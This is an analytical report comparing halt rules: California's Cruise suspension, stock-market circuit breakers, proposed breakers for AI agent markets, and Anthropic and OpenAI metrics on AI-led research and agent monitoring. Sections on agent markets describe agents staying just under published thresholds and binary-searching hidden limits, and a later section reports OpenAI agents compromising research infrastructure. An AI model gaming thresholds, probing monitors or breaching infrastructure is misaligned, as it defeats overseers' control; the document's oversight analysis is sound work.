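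The second ground is that Cruise misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed officials on October 3 ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the taxi later moved again. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. The Robot Report says Cruise disputed the DMV's account, replying that it had shown the complete video several times at the meeting.

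The order contains no crash rate, mileage or comparison with human drivers. The event would count as one injury crash in crash statistics whether or not the taxi moved again. One such crash would not trigger a sensible rate threshold either. On the San Francisco streets where Waymo drives, the human benchmark is 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so human drivers would have at least one in a given million miles about 32% of the time.

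The DMV could act on a single event because of what it revealed about the design. Driverless taxis in a fleet share software, so the others might well repeat a manoeuvre that one makes after a collision, whereas one human driver's terrible decision is little guide to how other drivers will behave. A crash rate leaves out this information about the design. It also depends on honest reporting, which the DMV doubted it was getting.

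Outsiders could not have calculated Cruise's crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles from 2021 to 2024, but federal rules did not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove, and only Waymo did so voluntarily.

The DMV had already halved Cruise's fleet of 300 driverless cars in August, after one collided with a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). It still took 22 days to suspend Cruise after the October crash, and 11 days after receiving the full video. A numerical rule might have triggered the suspension sooner if it had measured the right thing, but few people would have thought to include pedestrian dragging in such a rule.

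To resume service, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could request a hearing within five days, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days, but the suspension stayed in force meanwhile. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) extended the halt to driverless testing and set no end date. The DMV would lift the suspension only when Cruise had met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction". Cruise could still test with a safety driver and so collect evidence of a fix, but neither document specified how many miles or what results would be enough.

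### Current rules for restricting a fleet

In April 2026, California adopted rules that give its DMV graduated powers over companies with a permit to operate commercially.

| Action | Main grounds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction, such as fewer vehicles, a smaller area, shorter hours or a test driver on board | A problem that does not require full suspension; the DMV can act at once if there is an imminent hazard | The company submits data on how it fixed the problem, and the DMV is satisfied |
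| Suspension or revocation after 30 days' notice | Inadequate insurance, misleading or missing information, other breaches of the rules, or an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death | The company describes its fix, and the DMV is satisfied |
| Immediate suspension or revocation | Misrepresented safety information, undisclosed functions, an open federal recall of the driving system, or performance that poses an imminent hazard | As above, with a hearing within 21 days of a request |

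None of these grounds includes a crash rate. The misrepresentation ground used against Cruise remains. The other ground used against Cruise has changed from vehicles "not safe for the public's operation" to an "imminent hazard", which seems to set a higher bar for acting without notice. For risks that develop more slowly, the DMV would have to give 30 days' notice or impose a restriction.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a requirement that companies test their cars for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to operate commercially. At the human injury-crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Meeting the minimum therefore can't show that a car is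 as safe as a human driver, and the DMV relies on the company's safety case for that.

Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then demand more information, but no set number of notices leads to a suspension.

The California DMV no longer requires companies testing autonomous cars to report every disengagement, meaning each time the car left autonomous mode. Commentators had used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary interventions. A company could also have improved its ranking by telling test drivers to intervene less, which a regulator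 should not encourage. Companies now report system failures that require a person to take over.

Companies with commercial permits must now give the DMV their crash reports and quarterly mileage, so the department can calculate a crash rate for each fleet and could base a rule on it. A fair comparison with human drivers still requires the kind of sorting that IIHS did by hand.

Federal oversight focuses mainly on defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, and a recall can follow even if no one has shown that the fleet's crash rate exceeds a limit. California can immediately suspend vehicles covered by an open recall of their driving system. For heavy vehicles and public transport, orders from other federal agencies can have the same effect. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes, but IIHS describes the database as primarily a tool for tracking defects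 and enforcing recalls. IIHS wants a national system that also collects mileage, because the present one is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

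## Automatic trading halts and their proposed use for AI agents

California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, and no rule required it to act at a set threshold. Stock exchanges, by contrast, use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a share index falls by a set percentage. The halt usually takes effect within a minute or so, and nobody has to establish the cause first. Exchanges have used circuit breakers for more than thirty years, with some instructive failures, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed similar rules for markets in which AI agents trade with each other.

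### The US rule

The US metric is the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from its previous closing value.

| Fall from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All share trading halts for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Markets close for the day | Markets close for the day |

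The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. After 15 minutes, the exchanges may reopen trading in each stock through an auction, which has no deadline for finishing. Futures on the index restart five minutes earlier, so traders have some idea of the market's level before the auctions begin.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, made the rule permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The exchanges must report on every halt within six months. They must also review any fall of more than 5%, even if it doesn't trigger a halt.

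The exchanges took years to arrive at these thresholds. The first rule, from 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, which was then 12% of its value. Share prices rose, and by July 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the limit to 350 points, but on October 27, 1997, it halted trading after a fall of 4.54%, which the industry later agreed was too small to justify a stop. A fixed limit on a chatbot's daily violations similarly becomes stricter as people use the chatbot more.

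They then switched to percentages, starting at 10%, and soon had the opposite problem. On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and rebounded within minutes, without triggering a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered one, because the first threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. The present thresholds date from 2012. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and advisers from trading firms, says the industry decided "in effect, to split the difference".

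### Four halts in March 2020

The new thresholds triggered nothing for eight years, then halted trading four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

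The halt itself worked well. Trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 shares and funds and in nearly all of about 900,000 options series. Some options kept trading after the halt messages went out, and the exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The exchanges concluded that they did, because prices moved less from second to second afterwards. The SEC found no apparent harm but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, which left almost no earlier trading to compare with, and because US share prices normally settle down during the morning.

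### China's rule of January 2016

China's automatic trading halt rule lasted four trading days. According to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2016), the rule tracked the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index moved 5% in either direction, trading paused for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading ended for the day.

On January 4, the rule's first day in force, the index's loss reached the 5% threshold at 1:13 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and in less than six minutes the loss reached 7% (Xu, 2016, *A股熔断 三大信号牵动后市*). The bank UBS found that about 11% of the day's turnover in the index's shares took place in those last minutes (cnyes, 2016). Turnover per minute was nearly three times that of the rest of the day. UBS thought investors had rushed because they feared being unable to sell.

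The regulator defended the rule the next morning as a "cooling-off period" and asked for time to adjust it. On January 7 the index was down 5% at about 9:42 a.m. and 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The trading day lasted 29 minutes, and the pause took up about half of it. That evening the regulator suspended the rule from January 8, saying it had amplified the market's swings.

Factors other than the rule started the sell-off. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, economic data were weak, and investors worried about the currency. Xu judged that the circuit breaker magnified the fall but was not its main cause. For example, investment funds sold shares because they needed cash for customers' withdrawals and might not be able to sell later.

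### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can help to trigger itself, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who may need to sell today has a reason to sell before a halt makes it impossible. The sale moves the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

The best theoretical case for the magnet effect comes from Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, who modelled the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices swing much more as they approach the threshold, large falls become more likely and trading surges, so the market reaches the threshold more often. Their analysis of market data supports these predictions. They also find that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, so the magnet effect doesn't by itself show that a market should have no breaker.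 Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model traders who sell only because they fear that others will. In their model, a well-calibrated breaker prevents the panic.

Data on single shares are more plentiful, because some exchanges limit how far each share may move in a day. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews this work and finds no consensus on whether prices accelerate as they approach a limit. One study of 345 Taiwanese shares, using five-minute returns from 1998 and 1999, found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. Another, of 439 Taiwanese shares in 2000, found acceleration towards both. A study of US Treasury bond futures found instead that prices tended to turn back. These results are also only weak evidence about market-wide halts, because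 a share at its limit can often keep trading at that price.

The main evidence against a magnet effect in market-wide halts comes from March 2020. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' trade association, examined trades and quotes around the four halts. They found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 and recovered before reaching the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell past 7% and settled at levels unrelated to any threshold.

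That last observation is weak evidence about the magnet effect, which concerns whether prices speed up before a threshold, not where they stop afterwards. There was also little approach to observe, since the market hit the threshold one second after opening on March 16 and reached it during ordinary trading only on March 18. The exchanges and their trade association also have an interest in the rule's reputation, though this doesn't make their data wrong.

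The two countries' experiences may be compatible. The 7% halt made American investors wait at least 15 minutes, while the 7% threshold in China locked investors in until the next day, and a pause at 5% had just brought that threshold within reach. Because the consequences of being caught were much worse in China, investors there had a stronger incentive to rush to trade before the halt.

### Why the gap between thresholds matters

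A first halt can calm a market only if there is room for it to move afterwards without triggering the second. Suppose the index wanders at random after a restart, with no magnet effect at all. The chance that it falls a further $g$ percentage points at some time before the close is about

$$P=2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the index's movement over the rest of the day. If $\sigma$ is 3 points, the American gap of 6 points gives a 4.6% chance of a second halt. China's gap of 2 points gives a 50% chance.

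China's effective gap on January 7 was smaller still. According to Tang (2016), calculating the index across two exchanges and stopping the trading systems took time, and by the first halt the index was down 5.38%. This delay left only 1.62 points before the second halt, which raises the chance to 59%.

However, chance alone doesn't explain the speed of the fall. On the same assumptions, an index restarting as it did on January 4 would fall another 2 points within six minutes only about 1% of the time. Sell orders that built up during the pause and the magnet effect may each explain part of the speed.

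| Halt | Fall at first halt | Second threshold | Trading time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 27, 1997 | 4.54% | 7.2% | 24 minutes |
| China, January 4, 2016 | about 5% | 7% | under 6 minutes |
| China, January 7, 2016 | 5.38% | 7% | about 2 minutes |
| US, March 16, 2020 | about 7% | 13% | not reached |

After the 1997 halts, SEC staff suggested that selling may have increased because the two thresholds were so close together and the second closed the market for the day. China later adopted an even narrower gap. If the US had used a 2-point gap in March 2020, with a full closure at 9%, the same price movements would have closed the market for the day on three of the four dates. One was March 18, when the index recovered from a 9.83% loss to close down 5.2%.

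South Korea now provides the most frequent examples. Its thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%, and a fall must last more than a minute, which filters out momentary dips. Halts at the first two thresholds last 20 minutes and end with a ten-minute auction at a single price, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On November 6, 2026, the exchange activated a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

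Korea also has a milder first step. When index futures have been down 5% for at least a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes while other trading continues. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes its use on November 23. The milder step doesn't always prevent the stronger one, and on July 28 the exchange took both in one morning.

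### Circuit breakers for markets of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that human-level general intelligence first appears in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. The agents would specialise, delegate tasks and buy services from each other. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so the paper proposes confining the agents to a controlled market and monitoring that market. Circuit breakers are one of the many safeguards it proposes there.

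The suggested indicators include a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The response would depend on severity. A local problem might lead to higher transaction fees, or a cap on how often particular fast-moving agents may call a service. For the most severe problems, the breaker would pause all non-essential activity across the market. A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume once analysts had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

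Tomašev and colleagues supply three of the five parts of a halt rule: candidate metrics, actions and a restart condition. They don't give thresholds or measurement periods, and they say that many of their measures still need development.

Choosing the denominator would be difficult. Suppose 100 agents each make ten transactions a minute, and one of them creates 900 copies of itself that trade at the same rate. Total transactions rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a minute, while transactions per agent stay at ten. A rule based on the rate per agent would miss the tenfold increase, while one based on the total would catch it but would also halt a market that had only gained 900 new customers.

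### Agents that see a threshold coming

Agents could probably anticipate a published threshold at least as well as traders do, and an agent with a deadline might rush its remaining transactions through before the halt. This could be worse than the stock market's magnet effect, because selling brings a stock-market halt closer only if it moves prices, whereas the agent's extra transactions would count directly towards the limit.

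A group of agents could avoid triggering a halt by staying just below the threshold, because it controls its own transaction rate, whereas no ordinary trader controls the S&P 500. If the limit were 1,000 transactions a minute, the group could run at 990 indefinitely. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do this, so they want the triggers to be hidden and to change over time.

A secret limit would not stay secret if it never changed. In ten trials, a group could locate a fixed limit between 1,000 and 2,000 transactions a minute to within one transaction, by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. On average, about half of the trials would cause a halt, which ought to attract attention. A hidden trigger also makes things harder for honest users, who can't plan around it and would need an auditor to check it for them, as with AILuminate's hidden prompts.

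### Work left half-finished

When a stock market halts, each trade has either happened or not, and the exchanges can cancel the few that execute despite the halt. Halting an AI agent can leave a task partly done. The agent might have paid for something but not yet arranged delivery, or be halfway through moving a database.

Halting and restarting agents is harder when they delegate work. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, an agent preparing a financial report assigns the news search, the extraction of figures from company filings and the trend analysis to three other agents. If the halt reaches only the first agent, the others keep working for an agent that has stopped. If it reaches all four, the news may be out of date by the restart while the figures are still good, and something has to determine which parts to redo. Tomašev and colleagues therefore require the market to track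 every delegated sub-process and have a safe procedure for resuming.

The speed of a halt also matters. China's exchanges took long enough to stop trading that the index overshot the threshold by 0.38 points. If transactions between agents were doubling every ten seconds, a halt that took 30 seconds to carry out would take effect when activity was at eight times the threshold.

### The restart and its cost

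Stock exchanges resume trading after a fixed time. This suits a halt meant to give people time to think, and traders then set a new price in the reopening auction. Waiting 15 minutes does not fix faulty software, so Tomašev and colleagues are right to make the restart depend on a diagnosis. But a diagnosis has no natural deadline, so the halt could last for weeks, or the operator, losing money every hour, could be tempted to accept a convenient diagnosis.

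A staged restart might relieve some of this pressure. US exchanges already do a version of this by letting index futures trade before shares. An agent market could reopen its low-risk services first, at a reduced rate, while analysts continued to investigate the rest.

In China, the halts hurt people who needed to sell. In an agent market, much of the harm would fall on users whose agents had done nothing wrong, which is a good argument for the local responses. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring agents to post deposits, which they would lose for malicious or negligent actions, and requiring insurance against the harm agents cause. Neither measure would compensate users for a false halt. The exemption for "essential" activity could also become valuable, giving every operator a reason to claim it.

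### Simulations without a halt

As of early December 2026, no published experiment or simulation appears to have tested a market-wide halt among AI agents. Two studies from 2026 come close, and both give some reason to doubt the milder responses.

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in charge of a simulated local economy in Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. The agents were supposed to earn wages, run businesses and set prices, but they changed the price of only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items. Twenty agents that received a cash gift still held 96.7% of it 311 time steps later. Agents that respond so little to money might not slow down if a circuit breaker raised their transaction fees. Replacing the underlying language model changed every measured outcome, so an operator would probably have to recalibrate any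 threshold after a model upgrade.

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran 72 small populations of Claude Opus 4.8 agents while varying an incentive and a control on their behaviour. The populations switched abruptly from one pattern to another when the balance between incentive and control crossed a boundary. Close to the boundary, the outcome depended on the random starting conditions. Qian suggests that measures aimed at a whole population may either change its behaviour abruptly or have no effect. If that holds for larger markets, a fee that rises in small steps could have no effect for several steps and then stop far more activity than intended.

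A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could put the same agents through the same surge in activity with a public threshold, a hidden threshold and no threshold, then compare how fast transactions grow before the halt and how many tasks fail after the restart. Stock exchanges can't run this test because they can't repeat a trading day, such as January 4, 2016, without the circuit breaker.

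## Published measurements of AI-led research and agent oversight

Outsiders have limited information about the AI agents that help build new models inside AI companies, but two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published regular figures since September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. OpenAI reports, among other things, how many research tasks its agents complete. Most of these figures are ratio metrics, but so far they only provide information and don't trigger halts.

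### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's headline figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them under 542 headings, 378 of which are the most detailed categories. Claude investigated how Anthropic carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

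The ratio is the work that this model rated as AI-led divided by all the research and development work that Anthropic measured. It rose from less than 1% in February to about 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it alone.

The 26% figure depends on how much each category counts. If all 378 counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories. If those 98 were mostly quick jobs, AI would lead much less than 26% of the work, measured in hours.

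The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret, because the index reports the share of work above a cut-off. Suppose the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve, and the curve moves towards the AL4 cut-off at a steady pace. If the share above the cut-off rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it will pass 50% a little over two months later and reach 85% by the end of the next six months. In the six months before the rise, the share would have grown from about 0.003% to 1%, which nobody would have noticed. A threshold on this kind of share gives little warning unless someone updates the figure often.

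AI also changes which tasks exist. Before Anthropic published its index, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, raised this objection to "fraction of work done by AIs". Suppose a team does 100 tasks a week and AI leads 10 of them. Agents then make small experiments so easy that each week the team adds 100 it would not have run before, all AI-led. The AI-led share rises from 10% to 55%, although people still lead the same 90 tasks.

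Claude supplies the ratings, so its errors directly affect the measured share of AI-led work. If the same rater produced both the February and August values, it can't often have mistaken human-led work for AI-led work, or February's figure would have been higher. By August, however, far more work was probably near the boundary between collaborative and AI-led, with about 64% rated as collaborative. If the rater had wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as AI-led, the true AI-led share would be about 19%.

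Outside researchers could check Claude's ratings by rating a sample of the tasks without seeing them. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor these metrics among other duties and have access similar to that of its internal risk assessors. The public may still not see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

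### How well Anthropic oversees its agents

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks agents' actions before they take effect and can block or change them. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this system had blocked more than 21,000 of them, about 0.002% or one in 47,000.

Another system reviews what agents have already done. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and human reviewers get the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000.

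The share of actions blocked is hard to use as a safety measure because it depends on both how the agents behave and how well the monitor detects dangerous actions. Suppose agents take a billion actions and the monitor raises no false alarms. If 20,000 actions were dangerous and the monitor caught them all, it would block 0.002%. If 200,000 were dangerous and it caught a tenth, it would also block 0.002%, but 180,000 dangerous actions would go through. A rise in the share could mean that the agents are behaving worse or that the monitor has improved. Planting known harmful actions and counting how many the monitor stops would help tell these cases apart.

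Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the oversight gap is what ultimately matters. This gap is the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen it by producing more code and experiments than people can check. If Anthropic's agents doubled their activity while people still read 50 transcripts a week, the blocked share could stay at 0.002% while the share people read fell by half.

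Chan and colleagues propose using several metrics together, including counts of incidents in which AI subverts controls and retrospective studies of how well oversight worked. They would worry more about a rise in AI's use for high-stakes decisions if defects in AI-written work also rose.

### Where the computing power goes

Anthropic's third measurement divides the computing power used for each purpose, such as safety research, by the total. The data come from the company's records for July 13 to 20, 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An outsider can check a chip's workload more easily than Claude's opinion of who led a project.

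Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share of computing power doesn't prove a small safety effort. The share would also halve if the company doubled its total use while the safety team's weekly use stayed the same.

A one-week measurement can also miss large changes. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, and its computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) dropped sharply. A measurement of OpenAI for the week Anthropic chose would have left out nearly all of that drop.

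### OpenAI's completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Task length is the estimated time a person would need. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the denominator includes only tasks researchers delegated to agents.

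Success varies a lot with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts that 79% with a failure rate of 75% on complex inference coding, which concerns the software that runs a finished model for its users. The overall figure is an average weighted by what researchers hand over:

$$\text{overall success}=\sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of delegated tasks of kind $k$ and $s_k$ is the agents' success rate on them. The table simplifies by assuming that researchers delegate only those two kinds of task.

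| Situation | Training-run checks, share of tasks | Success on checks | Success on inference code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix that gives OpenAI's figure | 39% | 79% | 25% | 46% |
| Same agents, easier mix | 80% | 79% | 25% | 68% |
| Better agents, harder mix | 10% | 85% | 35% | 40% |

The same agents can gain 22 points if researchers stop giving them difficult code. Agents that improve at everything can appear to get worse because researchers trust them with harder work.

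The mix of tasks at OpenAI has changed. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, published on September 6, found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. The median researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at list prices. The rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved if the added tasks were harder, and overstates it if researchers mostly learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every month would separate the two effects, though the set would gradually stop resembling the work people actually do.

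Judging success adds more uncertainty. For the September figures, OpenAI used an automated classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If the November figure also leaves out unclear tasks, and they made up a fifth of the total, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had also needed at least one human intervention.

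### Why 26% and 46% are not comparable

The two headline figures measure different things, so they can't show whether OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Work that AI leads while people supervise | Tasks that agents complete without help |
| Denominator | All measured research and development work | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated |
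| Month | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Value | 26% | 46% |
| Earlier value | Under 1% in February | 23% in March |

In a hypothetical example, two laboratories have 1,000 tasks each. The first delegates 100 tasks to agents, which complete 90. OpenAI's kind of ratio, the share of delegated tasks that agents complete, is therefore 90%, but agents do only 9% of all the tasks. The second delegates 800 tasks and its agents complete 320. Its ratio is only 40%, but agents do 32% of all its tasks, more than three times the first laboratory's share.

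OpenAI has also compared agents' working time with people's. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Measured by time, agents did 76% of the work, but that share also counts time an agent spends on a failed experiment, even if it runs all night.

A fair comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic may be possible soon. OpenAI already sorts its agents' activity using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's automation scale. If both companies applied the same scale to the same list, and the same outside raters assessed a sample from each, their results would be roughly comparable.

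### From a display to an alarm

A display becomes an alarm when someone sets a value at which a named person must respond. Engineers who run large online services have a well-tested method for choosing that value, called the error budget, which Google popularised as part of its approach to software reliability.

The operator sets a target, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the failures that the operator agrees to tolerate. The burn rate $b$ is the actual error rate divided by the allowed one, so at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. With steady traffic, the share of the budget used in $w$ hours is

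$$\frac{b\,w}{30\times 24}=\frac{b\,w}{720}.$$

If errors run at 14.4 times the allowed rate, one hour uses $14.4/720=2\%$ of the month's error budget, and the whole budget will be gone in 50 hours if nothing changes. Yet the error rate is only 1.44%, and a dashboard showing 98.56% success might not alarm anyone.

Google's guidance combines several windows, so that an outage triggers an alarm quickly and a slow leak still gets noticed.

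| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for working hours |

An alarm alone doesn't stop anything, but Google's example policy also includes a complete halt rule. When a service has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks, the team stops releasing changes, except urgent and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. The rule halts only changes to the service, which keeps running.

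Anthropic could use the same method for parts of its oversight. Suppose it promised to review 99.9% of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week more closely within a day. About 600 transcripts would be flagged each hour, and an average of 0.6 of them could be late. The one-hour alarm would trigger at nine late reviews. If delays were independent, nine would almost never occur by chance, so an alarm would very probably mean that part of the review system had failed.

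### Budgets for severe harms

An error budget suits late reviews, which are frequent and individually minor, but not severe harms. Over a billion decisions a month, a 99.9% target would allow a million failures, and no company could defend that if each failure were an agent deleting a research database or sending a model's weights to an outsider.

A stricter target doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the budget allowed one severe event a year, or one in 12 billion decisions. The first event would use the whole budget, so the burn rate couldn't give early warning. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the target would take about 36 billion decisions without an event, or three years at the August pace.

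A software team with budget left over can also release changes faster. Budgets are partly meant to allow this, because it settles arguments between people who want new features and people who want stability. Applied to severe harms, the same logic would let a company take more risks because it had not yet had a disaster.

Any company running agents already accepts some chance of severe harm, and writing that chance down as a number at least opens it to criticism. But the number would have to come from a predicted risk, as with Mushkani's hazard rate for city systems, and would be only as good as the prediction. It would be more practical to set budgets for the small failures that precede serious ones, such as late reviews or hours when a monitor is down, and to halt the relevant agents after a single confirmed severe event.

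On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its controls and extended its monitoring. No task-completion rate or share of AI-led work triggered the pause, just as no crash rate triggered Cruise's suspension.

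### No required action

Neither company ties these measurements to a required action. Wheatley reports that Anthropic describes their purpose as "giving society an opportunity to decide how to use this information". Anthropic also says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development. It has a separate early-warning threshold for automated research, which its models had plausibly crossed by July, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

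OpenAI promises to respond, "including by slowing or stopping", if it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It doesn't say what value of any published metric would count as unacceptable. It also argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself, but this requirement wouldn't make them halt.

There are good reasons not to tie a halt to the 26% AI-led share yet. AI-led work isn't harmful in itself, so the figure measures exposure to risk more than harm. A halt at a threshold such as 50% would also give Anthropic a reason to prefer a rater that classified borderline work as collaborative. A rise in AI-led work could instead trigger a requirement for more human review, which would address the oversight gap directly and would disrupt much less work if the alarm were false.

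A rule would also need to specify what happens to the computing power that a halt frees. On August 7, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the share allocated to Astra-class models dropped from about 25% to 11%, while the total allocation fell by about 2%.

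## Thresholds for a doubling or fivefold acceleration of AI progress

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for a sharp acceleration of AI progress, which could result from AI doing more of their research. Neither company has to act when AI's share of its research passes a given level. The thresholds apply to the ratio of the speed at which AI capabilities are improving to either an earlier speed or the speed expected without AI's help. Anthropic's threshold is 2 and OpenAI's is 5. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold.

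### What each company's rule requires

The lower threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress across its models. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

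In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that by doubling it means two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, progress is growth in computing power multiplied by growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If each normally triples in a year, normal progress is ninefold a year, and doubling the rate means 81-fold progress ($9\times 9$) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

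Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets a threshold for the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement would be the step from its o1 model to o3 made in four weeks, which implies a normal time of about 20 weeks.

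| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Double | Five times |
| Compared with | The rate expected without much help from AI, and the fastest extended progress seen without it | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Duration | One year | Several months |
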